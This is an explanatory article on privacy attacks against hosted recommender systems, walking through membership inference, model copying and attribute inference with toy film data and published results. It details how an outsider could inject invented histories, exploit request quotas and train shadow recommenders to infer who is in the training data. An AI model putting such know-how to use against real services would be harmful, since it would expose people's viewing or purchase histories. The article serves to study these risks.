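# What an outsider can learn about people from a hosted recommender system: privacy attacks with black-box access

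## What is a hosted recommender, and what counts as a privacy attack on one?

A recommender system ranks items for a person, using records of what that person and other people have done. Each record is an interaction, such as a purchase, rating, click or play, and these records are the private data. Shops use recommenders to choose which products to show, streaming services use them to suggest films and songs, and social networks use them to suggest acquaintances. The person usually sees only the K highest-ranked items, called a top-K list, without the scores used to rank them.

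Many businesses rent a recommender instead of building one. The provider runs it on its own computers and returns lists of recommendations on request. Outsiders cannot read the system's records about people, but the lists depend on those records, and since 2011 researchers have been trying to use the lists to learn about the people.

### From a table to a list

This example uses a film service with five users and six films. Crypt, Fang and Howl are horror films; Paris, Roses and Vows are romances. A 1 means the user watched the film.

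| | Crypt | Fang | Howl | Paris | Roses | Vows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eva | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Collaborative filtering makes recommendations from the pattern of 1s alone. It needs no genres, actors or plot summaries.

One way to do it is item by item. *Amazon.com Recommendations* (Linden, Smith and York, 2003) describes the version that Amazon's shop then used for more than 29 million customers. For each item, the algorithm finds what else its buyers bought and computes the similarity between the item and each of those other items. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two items' columns. When the columns contain only 1s and 0s, this is the number of people who chose both items, divided by the square root of the product of the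 two audience sizes. Fang has three viewers and Howl has two, and Ben and Chloe watched both, so their similarity is 2/√(3×2), or 0.82. Crypt and Howl share only Ben, which gives 1/√(2×2), or 0.50. Fang and Roses share only Chloe, which gives 1/√(3×3), or 0.33.

Ana has watched Crypt and Fang. Adding up each unseen film's similarity to those two gives Howl 1.32, Roses 0.33, and Paris and Vows 0 each, so Ana's top-2 list is Howl, then Roses. Roses is on the list because of Chloe, the only viewer who has watched both a horror film and a romance. Without Chloe's row, the score for Roses drops to zero. Real services have far more users, and one person seldom matters this much, but the example shows how one person's viewing can affect another person's list.

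The other classic method, matrix factorisation, gives every user and every item a short vector of numbers. The score for a user and an item is the inner product of their vectors, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes vectors of 20 to 100 numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the inner products reproduce the known data as closely as possible.

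For a table of watched and unwatched films, Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, minimise

Σ c(p − x·y)² + λ(Σ‖x‖² + Σ‖y‖²)

The first sum runs over every cell of the table, including the zeros, because the 1s alone give no evidence of what people avoid. In each cell, p is the 1 or 0, x is the user's vector and y is the film's. The weight c increases with how much of the film the person watched, or how often they watched it. The λ term penalises large vectors, which keeps the model from matching the training data so closely that it predicts badly elsewhere (overfitting). The algorithm holds the item vectors fixed and solves for the user vectors, then holds the user vectors fixed and solves for the item vectors. After about ten rounds, the vectors change little.

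With two numbers per vector, equal weights and no penalty, a best fit to the film table gives Ana the vector (0.77, 0.09), Howl (0.72, 0.31) and Roses (−0.04, 1.11). Ana's score for Howl is then 0.77×0.72 + 0.09×0.31, or 0.58. Roses gets 0.07, Vows −0.10 and Paris −0.16, so the top-2 list is the same as before. The first number is high for horror and the second for romance, although the input contained no genres. Real factors often match genres less clearly, and Koren and colleagues call some completely uninterpretable.

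Sequential recommenders also use the order of a person's interactions to predict the next one. *RecRec* (2026) describes Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, as the standard architecture for these recommenders. In *Barlow Twins for Sequential Recommendation* (2025), the network turns a person's most recent items into a single vector, then scores each item in the catalogue by the inner product of that vector and the item's own vector.

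### Training and serving

A recommender can use a person's history at two points. During training, the provider fits the model's parameters, such as item vectors or a table of similar items, to everybody's records. During serving, the system looks up one person's history to answer a request for that person's list of recommendations.

Suppose that a sixth person, Finn, joins after training and watches Paris. No parameter owes anything to Finn. Yet the step with which Hu and colleagues solve for a user during training also works for a latecomer:

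x = (YᵀCY + λI)⁻¹YᵀCp

Y holds the item vectors, I is the identity matrix, C holds the person's weights, and p is their row of 1s and 0s. With the same equal weights and no penalty, Finn's vector is (−0.16, 0.37), which gives Roses 0.42 and Vows 0.20. Finn gets a list of romances as personal as Ana's. Privacy researchers call Ana a member, a user whose records trained the target recommender (the system under attack), and Finn a non-member. A list that fits someone's taste therefore does not prove that their data trained the model. This problem recurs throughout the research on membership.

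Commercial systems use data at both moments. Amazon Personalize is a recommender that Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out. According to AWS's *How new data influences real-time recommendations*, features with real-time personalisation use a new click immediately. Other features, such as suggestions of similar items, use it only after the next training, as do all features for records that a business uploads in bulk. Real-time updates cover only interactions with items that were present at the latest full training.

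Collaborative filtering has nothing to work with when a user has no history, which researchers call the cold start problem. The simplest remedy is to show the most popular items, here Fang and Roses with three viewers each. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) uses this rule in its experiments, giving members personalised lists and all non-members the most popular items. Amazon Personalize offers that option, but its personalised settings instead draw on the early histories of existing users, so a newcomer is more likely to see what other people tended to choose first. In either case, real-time features can respond to the newcomer's first click. Zhang and colleagues' rule no longer applies to Finn, who has watched one film.

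### The parties to a hosted service

In machine learning as a service (MLaaS), a provider runs a model that others can reach only through an interface that takes requests and returns outputs. Four parties matter. The provider trains and runs the model. A business, such as the film service, supplies its customers' records and pays for the lists. AWS's *What is Amazon Personalize?* describes this arrangement for video apps, shops and marketing emails. The customers produce the records and see the lists, but may never have heard of the provider. Everyone else is an outsider. One company can hold two of these roles, as Amazon did when it ran its own shop's recommender.

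Outsiders have at most black-box access, which means they see the model's outputs, and perhaps choose its inputs, without seeing its parameters, architecture or training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that an attacker may only reach the model indirectly, by typing into an app that sends the model a request and shows something based on the answer. An outsider can also easily become a customer, since anyone can open an account with most film services. Real interfaces vary a good deal in how much they return.

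The business also has only partial knowledge of the model. Shokri and colleagues found that the general machine-learning services of 2016 hid the details of models from the customers whose data trained them. Those services gave no warning about overfitting, a common reason why a model behaves differently on its training data, and little or no control over it. A film service in that position could leak its viewers' records without being able to check.

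### What an attacker may want

A recommender can reveal things about a person even if it wasn't trained on that person's records. If thousands of people who watch Paris go on to watch Roses, anyone who knows that Finn watched Paris can guess that Finn watched Roses too. Shokri and colleagues argue that no useful model can prevent such inferences, because they rest on facts about the whole population. They focus instead on what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about anyone else. That is a sensible standard for judging a model, but it leaves out inferences that can still expose Finn, and research on recommenders covers both kinds of exposure.

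*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022) sorts privacy attacks by whether the attacker steals membership, overall properties of the training data, private records or labels, or the model itself. From the perspective of the people in the table, the attacker's goals are to learn their membership, their interactions, or their personal attributes or ties, or to copy the model.

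Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether given records were in its training data. Shokri and colleagues give the standard example of harm, in which learning that a patient's clinical record was used to train a model associated with a disease can reveal that the patient has the disease. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about a recommender whose users share a health condition. The harm is much smaller for a general film service. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a person's membership in the training data may show only that they use the service, and separates this from finer questions, such as whether one particular purchase, or one tie between two users, was in the data. Membership inference can also be benign, as when people use it to test whether a company trained on their data.

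An attacker who seeks interactions wants to recover Ana's row of the table. A December 2009 lawsuit against Netflix illustrates the harm that exposing a row might cause. Netflix had published more than 100 million ratings by about 480,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommender. It had replaced names with numbers, but researchers identified some of the subscribers. According to Proskauer's *Netflix Sued for Largest Voluntary Privacy Breach to Date* (2009), the lead plaintiff, "Jane Doe", argued that her film history could expose her sexual orientation and damage her livelihood and her children's lives. These were allegations in a complaint, and the source was a published dataset rather than a recommender's lists, but an attack that recovered the same rows through the lists would threaten the same harm.

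Doe's fear was about an attribute that her films implied but that she had never told Netflix. Attackers may want such attributes (age, sex, orientation) or a person's ties to others, which a recommender can expose when the items it recommends are people. *Giving Your Phone Number to Facebook Can Be a Bad Idea* (Roberts, 2016) retells a report about a small-town psychotherapist whose patients began to appear among her friend suggestions on Facebook. One patient, a snowboarder in his thirties, was shown several strangers in their sixties and guessed correctly that they were connected through her practice. Facebook would neither confirm nor deny that phone contacts were the cause. This was not an attack, but two days later *Facebook and Discovering Your Sensitive Contacts in Two Easy Steps* (Weaver, 2016) argued that someone could easily use the suggestions to find sensitive contacts on purpose.

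The remaining goal is a surrogate model, a copy that the attacker fits to the target's outputs until it ranks items as the target does. This first harms whoever sells access to the target. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues exactly reproduced a digit classifier on Amazon's service with 650 queries, when Google charged at least $0.50 per thousand queries to a rented model. Their fastest attacks relied on precise confidence values, which a ranked list does not contain. The people in the data are at risk if the attacker then uses the copy to attack the training data. Tramèr and colleagues observe that many such attacks work better when the attacker can see inside the model, and *Model Stealing Attack against Recommender System* (2023) lists membership inference as a possible use of a copy.

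### How to score an attack

Most membership attacks give each person a score, and a higher score means "more likely a member". Let the five people in the table be the members, and let Finn and four friends be the non-members. Two attacks rank the ten of them, from most to least suspicious (M for a member, N for a non-member):

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
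| Attack A | M | M | M | M | N | N | N | N | N | M |
| Attack B | N | M | M | M | M | M | N | N | N | N |

To use either attack, someone has to pick a cut-off and label everyone above it a member. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real members who get the label, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members who get it. If the cut-off comes after the fourth name, Attack A has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 0%, and Attack B has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 20%.

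Researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), a single number that needs no cut-off. Google's guide for developers explains it as the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, which here means a member above a non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Five members and five non-members make 25 pairs. In Attack A, four members rank above all five non-members and the last member ranks above none, so the member ranks higher in 20 of the 25 pairs. In Attack B, each member ranks above four non-members, which also makes 20 pairs, so both attacks have an AUC of 0.8.

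Both attacks therefore have an AUC of 0.8, but only Attack A can identify a member without a false accusation. Attack B ranks a non-member highest, so any cut-off that flags anyone also flags that person. For this reason, He and colleagues particularly emphasize how attacks perform at low false positive rates, which matter even more when non-members far outnumber members.

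## What can an outsider see, send and know?

Black-box access covers very different situations. A subscriber who looks at a film service's home page has it, and so does a programmer who requests thousands of lists a minute for users of their choice. Five questions separate such attackers:

- What comes back from the recommender: a set of items, their order, or their scores as well?
- What can the attacker send?
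- Whose output does the attacker see?
- What does the attacker know beforehand?
- Does the attacker look once or keep watching?

Providers' documentation helps with several of these. AWS still offers Amazon Personalize, which does not appear in *Services in Sunset*, AWS's list of services it is closing down. Google Cloud renamed Vertex AI Search for commerce to AI Commerce Search on June 29, 2026, according to its *AI Commerce Search release notes*.

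Microsoft has withdrawn two services. It set March 31, 2026 as the closing date for Azure Intelligent Recommendations and had no equivalent to offer customers. Microsoft's *Ending Support in 2026* gives October 1, 2026 for Azure Personalizer, which ranked options using details that a business sent with each request. Businesses had been unable to set up new copies of Personalizer since September 2023, according to *Data and privacy for Personalizer*.

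These documents describe what a business's software can do with an interface key, the secret credential that the provider requires with each request. The business's customers see only what the business chooses to display.

### What comes back

An attacker sees at least a set of items. Their order adds information, and scores add more. In the film example, Ana's top film by item similarity was Howl, with a score of 1.32. If Chloe had never joined the service, Howl would have one viewer, and Crypt and Fang would have two each. Howl's similarity to each of them would be 1/√(2×1), or 0.71, and its score would be 1.41. Howl comes first in either case, so Ana's top film alone doesn't reveal whether Chloe joined. Someone who knew the rest of the table could tell from the score that Chloe was missing. A top-2 list would also help them, because Roses would tie with Paris and Vows at zero instead of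 being clearly second.

Most attacks on recommenders assume the outsider sees a ranked list without scores. This is the practical case according to He and colleagues, who warn that a short list can hide the patterns that separate members from non-members. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (Yue, He and colleagues, 2021) assumes a longer list of 100 items, also without scores.

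A key holder can sometimes get more than that. According to AWS's *GetRecommendations*, Amazon Personalize returns 25 items by default and up to 500 on request, in descending order of score. Whether it also returns the scores depends on the algorithm the business chose. Two algorithms for personal lists return them, according to AWS's *Real-time item recommendations in Amazon Personalize*, but the similar-items and popularity algorithms and the ready-made recommenders for shops and video services do not.

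Where Personalize does return scores, they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Each score is e raised to the power of the user–item inner product, divided by the sum of these values over all scored items. For Ana's four unseen films, the matrix factorisation example gave inner products of 0.58 (Howl), 0.07 (Roses), −0.10 (Vows) and −0.16 (Paris). If the system scored only those four, Ana's scores would be 0.39, 0.23, 0.20 and 0.18. The logarithm of the ratio between any two scores is the difference between their inner products, so a key holder can calculate how far apart two films are for Ana inside the model, which the order alone does not show.

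Google's service returns ranked product identifiers, 20 by default. It adds scores only if the caller turns on the returnScore option, which is listed in Google's API reference.

Other steps can alter a list before a customer sees it. Google Cloud's *Get recommendations* describes how Google's service can move the more expensive of two similarly relevant products up the list, or spread the results over more categories. Personalize can insert promoted items, as well as little-known items to find out whether people like them, which AWS calls exploration. With its newest algorithm for personal lists, Personalize labels these items with the reason for their inclusion, so a key holder can discard them before analysing the list. A customer usually can't identify them, and may mistake a promotion for evidence about somebody's taste.

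### What the attacker can send

An ordinary customer can click on items in their own account, open more accounts, and visit any item's page to see what the shop recommends beside it. Some attacks need more freedom. Yue and colleagues, for example, send the recommender invented user histories, each a sequence of items, and record the list it returns after each item.

On some services, key holders can easily choose the interactions sent with a request. Shaped's *The Cold Start User Problem* describes a ranking request that can include a list of interactions, so the caller can supply any history. A request to Google's service carries a single event, such as a visit to a product page, and a visitor ID. Google Cloud says it uses this event as context and does not record it. A key holder can therefore test how one extra click would change someone's list without altering that person's stored history.

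A request to Amazon Personalize has no field for a history. The caller names a user or an item, and can add context such as a location or a device type. But a caller can store an invented history first. An answer on AWS re:Post, the company's help forum, describes a similar method for anonymous visitors, in which the caller sends the visitor's events under a session ID, waits one or two seconds, then requests a list under the same ID. Each call that sends events can record up to ten, so a history of 50 films takes five calls.

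Someone without a key can get a similar result by opening an account and clicking on 50 films, if the service responds to clicks in real time. This is slower, and each new history needs a fresh account or session. Yue and colleagues build their more realistic histories by repeatedly choosing an item from the latest recommendations, and argue that this activity is hard to distinguish from a real user's.

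Invented activity may also enter the training data, which matters for attacks that rely on fake users. AWS's *Recording real-time events to influence recommendations* states that Personalize trains on activity recorded under a session ID only if at least one event links the session to a user ID. An anonymous visitor can thus receive a personal list without becoming a member, as Finn did, but a fake account with a user ID can become a member at the next training.

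An attacker can also use an empty account to see what the target recommends to people it knows nothing about. *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks* (Chi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this and treats the result as a list of generally popular items. That assumption fits Google's service, where, according to Google Cloud's *Frequently asked questions*, visitors with no history first see the most popular products and get more personal results as they click. It fits the personalised settings of Amazon Personalize less well, because they draw on existing users' early histories. Recombee, another hosted service, personalises lists for anonymous visitors based on what they do during the current visit (*A lot of our users aren't logged in*), so an attacker there would have to collect the list before clicking on anything.

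The providers' default limits allow a key holder to send requests at a high rate. AWS's *Amazon Personalize endpoints and quotas*, in the edition for its China regions, lists a limit of 500 recommendation requests a second for each deployed model. At that rate, a key holder could collect lists for a million users in 33 minutes. Google Cloud allows 60,000 predictions a minute per project and the same number per user, so the per-user limit adds no protection. As a defence, a shop can set much lower limits on its own website.

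### Whose output the attacker sees

An attacker's own list can reveal something about other people, as Roses on Ana's list did about Chloe. Public lists, such as the related products on an item's page, can too, and anyone can read them without an account.

How much a public list can reveal depends on the data it was built from. Google's service offers two kinds of list that are the same for every visitor. Its Similar Items model uses only the product catalogue, so its lists can't expose anybody's purchases. Its Frequently Bought Together model learns from customers' purchases, and Google Cloud recommends training it on one to two years of them. Both kinds of list can appear as a row of products under the one a shopper is viewing, so shoppers may find it hard to judge what a list was built from.

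Many membership attacks require something much harder to obtain, the list that the service shows to the target person.

### What the attacker knows beforehand

The catalogue is usually public. Attackers often also need item features, which a list of titles doesn't provide. These are vectors used to measure how similar two sets of items are. Chi et al. compute them by matrix factorisation from a dataset of users' ratings, which they assume the attacker has generated or collected from the internet. Their attack doesn't require data resembling the target's training data, but it does require ratings of the same items. He et al. point out that vectors estimated this way may differ from those inside the target recommender, and that the errors can bias any attack that compares items by similarity.

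Other attacks rely on a shadow recommender, which the attacker trains on their own data to imitate the target. Because the attacker chose its members, they can study how its lists for members differ from its lists for non-members. The attack works best when the shadow's training data closely resembles the target's. Chi and colleagues object that earlier papers describe ways for an attacker to generate such data, but their experiments often use a held-out part of the target's own dataset instead. A real attacker would rarely have such a close match, so these experiments probably overstate how well the attack works.

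It can also help an attacker to know the target's architecture, the type of model it uses. Yue and colleagues first assume that the attacker knows the architecture, for instance that it is a Transformer, and then also try copies with a different one. They assume that the attacker has no access to the training data, or even to figures on how popular each item is.

Finally, the attacker may know some or all of the target person's history. People publish parts of their own histories in reviews, ratings and playlists, and friends or relatives may know other parts. An attacker can find out three films that Ana has watched far more easily than all of them. One who already has all of Ana's interactions can learn only whether the model was trained on them.

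### One look or many

A single list mixes the effects of everything the system has learned, but an attacker who has lists from two different days can look at what changed.

Personal lists can change quickly. Amazon Personalize can respond within seconds of a click, and Google's two main models for personal lists take new behaviour into account immediately. Anyone who could monitor Ana's list continuously might therefore guess what Ana had just watched. Lists of related items change more slowly, because they depend on training. Google retrains its models every day, though new events can take up to 48 hours to affect them, and Amazon automatically retrains its ready-made recommenders every week.

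The interval between trainings determines how many people's actions could have contributed to a change that an outsider sees in a public list. If Roses appears beside Fang after a weekly training, any customer active that week may have contributed, which could mean a handful of people on a quiet service or millions on a large one. Lists can also change for reasons unrelated to what anyone watched. For example, with some algorithms, AWS updates the model every two hours so that recommendations can include newly added items.

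### Who could see the target's list?

Papers on membership inference tend not to explain how an attacker would get the target's recommendations. Chi and colleagues describe in some detail how to open an empty account, but for the target they write only that the attacker queries the model and obtains the recommended items. They also take the person's history as given. This works in an experiment because the researchers run the recommender and hold everyone's records. Outside the laboratory, how an attacker could get the recommendations depends on who the attacker is.

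A shop's customer can see only their own recommendation lists and the public ones. To see Ana's list, another customer would need her password, a shared account or a look at her screen. Google Cloud tells businesses never to cache personalised results or return them to a different end user, so a shop that follows these instructions gives one customer no way to request another's list. Partners, housemates and parents are more plausible attackers than strangers because they may well have access to the account. But then they can often open its viewing history too, so they have little need to infer it.

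A business with the access keys can request a list of recommendations for any of its users. In Google's console, an employee can enter a visitor ID and preview that visitor's recommendations. But the business supplied the underlying records itself. AWS's *Amazon Personalize FAQs* describes the models as private and trained on the business's own data, so a business can't use its model to spy on another company's customers. It might still run an attack as a test, to find out how much someone could learn from its lists.

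The greater danger is a person who has the key but not the records, such as a thief or a contractor. They could request a great many lists and might also get scores, but they would still have to work out which ID belongs to Ana. Google Cloud says the visitor ID is often a session identifier from a cookie, which an outsider could not link to a name without some other record.

A third party may see exposure logs, which record the items a service showed to each person. Businesses have reasons to keep these logs. For example, Amazon Personalize accepts them as training data and calls them impressions. Recommendations can also leave the website by email. Google Cloud explains how to put them in newsletters, and the company that sends the newsletters may then handle a personal list for every subscriber. That company can see many people's recommendations for months but can't send the recommender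 anything. If its logs also record clicks, it already has part of each person's history without any attack.

| | Shop's customer | Key holder | Third party with exposure logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees scores | Rarely | On some services | Only if the log includes them |
| Can send invented histories | Slowly, by clicking | Yes, on many services | No |
| Sees the target's list | Only through the target's account or screen | Yes, with the right ID | Yes, if the log covers the target |
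| Has the target's history | Only what they already know | Yes, if it is the business itself | Sometimes in part |
| Can watch over time | Own and public lists | Any list | Yes, for as long as the logs last |

An attacker who knows Ana's history but can't see Ana's list might try to recreate that list by entering the same films into a new account. On a service that personalises in real time, the new account gets a personal list whether or not Ana was a member. This defeats an attack like that of Chi and colleagues, which assumes that non-members get popular items. The only remaining evidence of membership would be the effect of Ana's records on the model's parameters, and that effect is likely to be much smaller.

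### Why federated training is a separate case

Federated training builds a recommender without collecting everyone's records in one place. Each person's phone keeps that person's records and receives a copy of the current model. The phone adjusts the model to fit those records and sends the adjustments, called an update, to a central server. The server combines updates from many phones into a new model and sends it out to phones.

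An update can reveal far more than a list of recommendations. Suppose Ana's phone adjusts only the vectors of the films she has watched. Its update then contains changes for Crypt and Fang and zeros for the other four films, so whoever runs the server can read Ana's history from it. Real systems can add protections against this, but He and colleagues still count shared updates as a possible source of membership leaks.

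Attacks on federated training are a serious privacy problem, but they fall outside black-box access. The server's operator sees changes to the model's parameters before anyone has asked for a recommendation, and the phones' owners have a copy of the model on their devices. An outsider who reads recommendation lists on a website has neither, so results from these attacks are weak evidence of what that outsider could learn.

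### The attacks compared

The table gives the usual form of each family of attack. Individual papers vary the details.

| Attack | What comes back | What the attacker sends | Whose output | Known beforehand | Once or over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference with a shadow recommender | Top-K list | Nothing, or the target's history | The target's | The target's history, similar data, often the architecture | Once |
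| Shadow-free membership inference | Top-K lists | An empty account | The target's and the attacker's own | The target's history, ratings for item features | Once |
| Tracking of related-item lists | Ranked related items | Nothing | Public | Some of the target's interactions | Over time |
| Fake-neighbour attack | Top-K lists | Several accounts that copy part of the target's history | The attacker's own | Part of the target's history | Once, after the system has processed the accounts |
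| Attribute inference from a personal list | Top-K list | Nothing | The target's | Lists from people whose attributes the attacker knows | Once or over time |
| Model copying | Ranked lists | Many invented histories | The attacker's own | The catalogue, sometimes the architecture | One period with many requests |
| Prompt attack on a language-model recommender | Text or a list of items | Written questions | The attacker's own | Interactions that the target may have had | Once or a few times |

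## Can an attacker detect training data by building an imitation recommender?

An attacker needs examples of both members, the people whose records trained the recommender, and non-members to learn how the recommender treats them differently. But a film service does not publish whose records it used. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues addressed this problem in the first membership attack on recommenders by training a shadow recommender, an imitation whose members the attacker knows.

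### How the attack works

The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker finds a table of ratings that covers every item in the catalogue, factorises it and keeps only the item vectors.
2. The attacker trains the shadow recommender on some of the users in a second dataset. These users are its members and get personalised lists. The remaining users are non-members and get the most popular items.
3. For each of these users, the attacker averages the vectors of the items in the person's history, averages the vectors of the recommended items, and subtracts the second average from the first.
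4. The attacker trains a classifier, a small neural network, to tell the members' difference vectors from the non-members'.
5. For the person under attack, the attacker calculates the same difference from that person's history and the target's list, and the classifier gives a probability of membership. Above one half, the answer is "member".

Suppose the attacker's ratings table gives the item vectors from the film example, and each recommendation list contains one film. Crypt is (0.78, 0.05) and Fang is (1.05, 0.31), so Ana's history averages (0.91, 0.18). The service recommends Howl, which is (0.72, 0.31), and subtracting that from her average gives a difference of (0.19, −0.13). Finn, a non-member, has watched only Paris, which is (−0.30, 0.84), and gets a popular film. If that film is Fang, the difference is (−1.35, 0.53), much further from zero than Ana's. If it is Roses, at (−0.04,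 1.11), the difference is only (−0.26, −0.27), and Finn looks a lot like a member.

The classifier sees the whole vector, so it can use the direction of the difference as well as its size. All the shadow's non-members get the same popular items, so their recommendations average to a single point, which depends on what is popular in the shadow's data. A classifier that relies on that point may do very well on the shadow and badly on a target where other items are popular.

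### What happens as the attacker knows less

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on Amazon Digital Music reviews, Last.fm listening records and MovieLens-1M film ratings. They kept only users with at least 20 interactions and split each dataset into three separate parts, for the item vectors, the shadow recommender and the target recommender. The recommendation lists normally had 100 items. The recommenders used item-based collaborative filtering, a latent factor model (a form of matrix factorisation), or neural collaborative filtering, which scores each user and item with a neural network.

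The attack is easiest when the attacker knows the target's algorithm and has data from the same source. In that case, the AUC reached 0.987 for neural collaborative filtering on Amazon Digital Music, and 0.998 for both the neural and the item-based recommender on MovieLens. The lowest AUC was 0.775, for the latent factor model on Amazon Digital Music.

Next, the attacker still has matching data but may have the wrong algorithm. The table shows the AUC for each combination on two of the datasets.

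| Shadow algorithm | Music, item-based target | Music, latent factor target | Music, neural target | Films, item-based target | Films, latent factor target | Films, neural target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item-based | 0.926 | 0.885 | 0.750 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.706 |
| Latent factor | 0.843 | 0.775 | 0.554 | 0.931 | 0.871 | 0.670 |
| Neural | 0.513 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.976 | 0.914 | 0.998 |

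On the music data, the attack trained on a neural shadow recommender is almost perfect when the target is also neural, but no better than guessing against the other two types. On the film data, a mismatch between shadow and target weakens the attack only slightly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the attack's better results on MovieLens to the density of that dataset, which has about 166 ratings per user. Amazon Digital Music has fewer than two before users with few ratings are removed.

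The paper also reports that the attack sometimes improves when the attacker knows less, but its results show this only against latent factor targets. On the music data, for instance, an item-based shadow scored an AUC of 0.885 against the latent factor model, while a shadow with the correct algorithm scored 0.775. The paper's own example, a rise from 0.871 to 0.931 on MovieLens, compares results for two different targets. Against the item-based target, switching to the latent factor shadow lowered the AUC from 0.998 to 0.931.

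In the final scenario, the attacker knows neither the data nor the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues highlight an AUC of 0.710, from a neural shadow trained on Last.fm and a latent factor target trained on MovieLens, but that example makes the attack look stronger than it usually is. *Debiasing Learning for Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports the attack's results for every pairing of the three algorithms across the music and film datasets. In those 18 cases, some of which used the same algorithm for the shadow and the target, the AUC ranged from 0.498 to 0.608, and in half of them it was 0.512 or lower.

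Even with a well-matched shadow recommender, the attack needs long recommendation lists to work well. For the item-based recommender on MovieLens, cutting the list from 100 items to 20 reduced the AUC from 0.998 to 0.764. The shorter length is close to the default on Google's and Amazon's services. Removing 30% of the shadow data also weakened the attack, reducing the AUC from 0.777 to 0.633 with latent factor models on Last.fm.

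An attacker can do worse with a poor imitation than with none. Zhang and colleagues also tried K-means clustering, which sorts the target's users into two groups by their difference vectors, without using a shadow recommender. Against the neural recommender on MovieLens, it scored 0.719, slightly higher than the attack with either shadow that used the wrong algorithm.

### Correcting for the mismatch

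Wang and colleagues blame two biases. Training data bias arises because the classifier learns from the shadow recommender's difference vectors but is applied to the target's, which can lie in quite a different region. Estimation bias is the error in the difference vectors that comes from the attacker's estimates of the item vectors.

To counter training data bias, the attack uses a variational auto-encoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and learns to rebuild the input from that code. The encoder compresses each difference vector into two codes, one meant to hold what the shadow and target recommenders have in common and the other what is specific to each. It trains on vectors from both recommenders, and the classifier receives both codes.

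Against estimation bias, they give each difference vector a weight, based on the ratio

p = (classifier's error with the true vector) / (classifier's error with the estimated vector)

If the classifier's error for one user is 0.8 with the attacker's vector and would be 0.2 with the true one, p is 0.25, and that user should count for less in training. The attacker doesn't know the true vector or the correct answer for the target's users, so the method uses its current best guess for both. It then alternates between updating the weights and retraining the encoder and classifier, so that each step improves the other.

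Wang and colleagues tested both attacks on 36 combinations of shadow and target recommenders using the music and film data, including combinations where both recommenders used the same kind of data. The original attack had an AUC above 0.8 in 10 combinations, and the debiased attack in 30. With a latent factor shadow trained on films and an item-based target trained on music, debiasing raised the AUC from 0.608 to 0.980. The debiased attack still failed for some combinations, such as a neural shadow trained on music and a neural target trained on films, where its AUC was only 0.521.

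Nearly all of the gain came from the alternating stage. With an item-based shadow trained on music and an item-based target trained on films, the original attack scored 0.525, adding the encoder alone gave 0.553, and the full method gave 0.999. The alternating stage probably does more than correct errors in the item vectors. The original attack used the same kind of vectors and scored 0.998 when the shadow matched that target, so the errors cannot have done much harm there. A more likely explanation is that the method's guesses about the target's users feed back into its training, and it gradually learns how those users divide into two groups.

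To do this, the attacker needs the histories and recommendation lists of many of the target recommender's users, but doesn't need to know which of them were in the training data. Zhang and colleagues' attack needs the history and recommendation list only of the person under attack. A company that holds both exposure logs and click logs might have this data for many users, but a shop's customer would not.

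As a possible substitute for the ratings table, Wang and colleagues used a small language model to turn the items' text descriptions into vectors. With a latent factor shadow and an item-based target, both trained on MovieLens, this change lowered the original attack's score from 0.931 to 0.505, but the debiased attack still scored 0.971. An attacker who can debias may therefore need only a catalogue with descriptions.

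### Has the signal gone, or only the cut-off?

In 2024 Chi and colleagues reran both attacks with the original code to compare them with their own attack, which uses no shadow recommender. The attacker knew neither the target's data nor its algorithm. The targets were item-based collaborative filtering, neural collaborative filtering and three sequential recommenders (BERT4Rec, Caser and GRU4Rec). They tested each target with two different shadow recommenders and measured accuracy, the share of people the attack labelled correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

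On MovieLens-1M, Zhang and colleagues' attack came within one percentage point of 50% in eight of the ten tests. The debiased attack came that close to 50% in three, but reached 98.4% in another. On Ta-feng, a dataset of grocery purchases, the debiased attack reached 94.7% against neural collaborative filtering with a shadow trained on films. The original attack also succeeded in some tests on Ta-feng, including one against the item-based recommender, where it reached 95.0%. The shadow attack can thus work very well or not at all when the shadow differs from the target. An attacker who knows none of the target's members has no direct way to tell whether it worked.

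Many of the failures have the same form. When a neural shadow recommender trained on Ta-feng was used to attack the item-based recommender on MovieLens, the true and false positive rates were both 1, so the classifier labelled everyone a member. Those labels are useless, but the classifier's scores may still help separate members from non-members.

Suppose a classifier gives the five members in the earlier scoring example scores between 0.97 and 0.99, and gives Finn and the four friends scores between 0.91 and 0.95. With a cut-off at 0.5, it labels all ten people as members, so the TPR and FPR are both 1 and the accuracy is 50%. The AUC is also 1, because every member ranks above every non-member, and a cut-off at 0.96 would separate them perfectly. If all ten people had scored 0.99, the TPR, FPR and accuracy would be the same, but the AUC would be 0.5. Accuracy measures how well the attacker's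 chosen cut-off works on this target, while the AUC measures how well the scores rank members above non-members, regardless of the cut-off.

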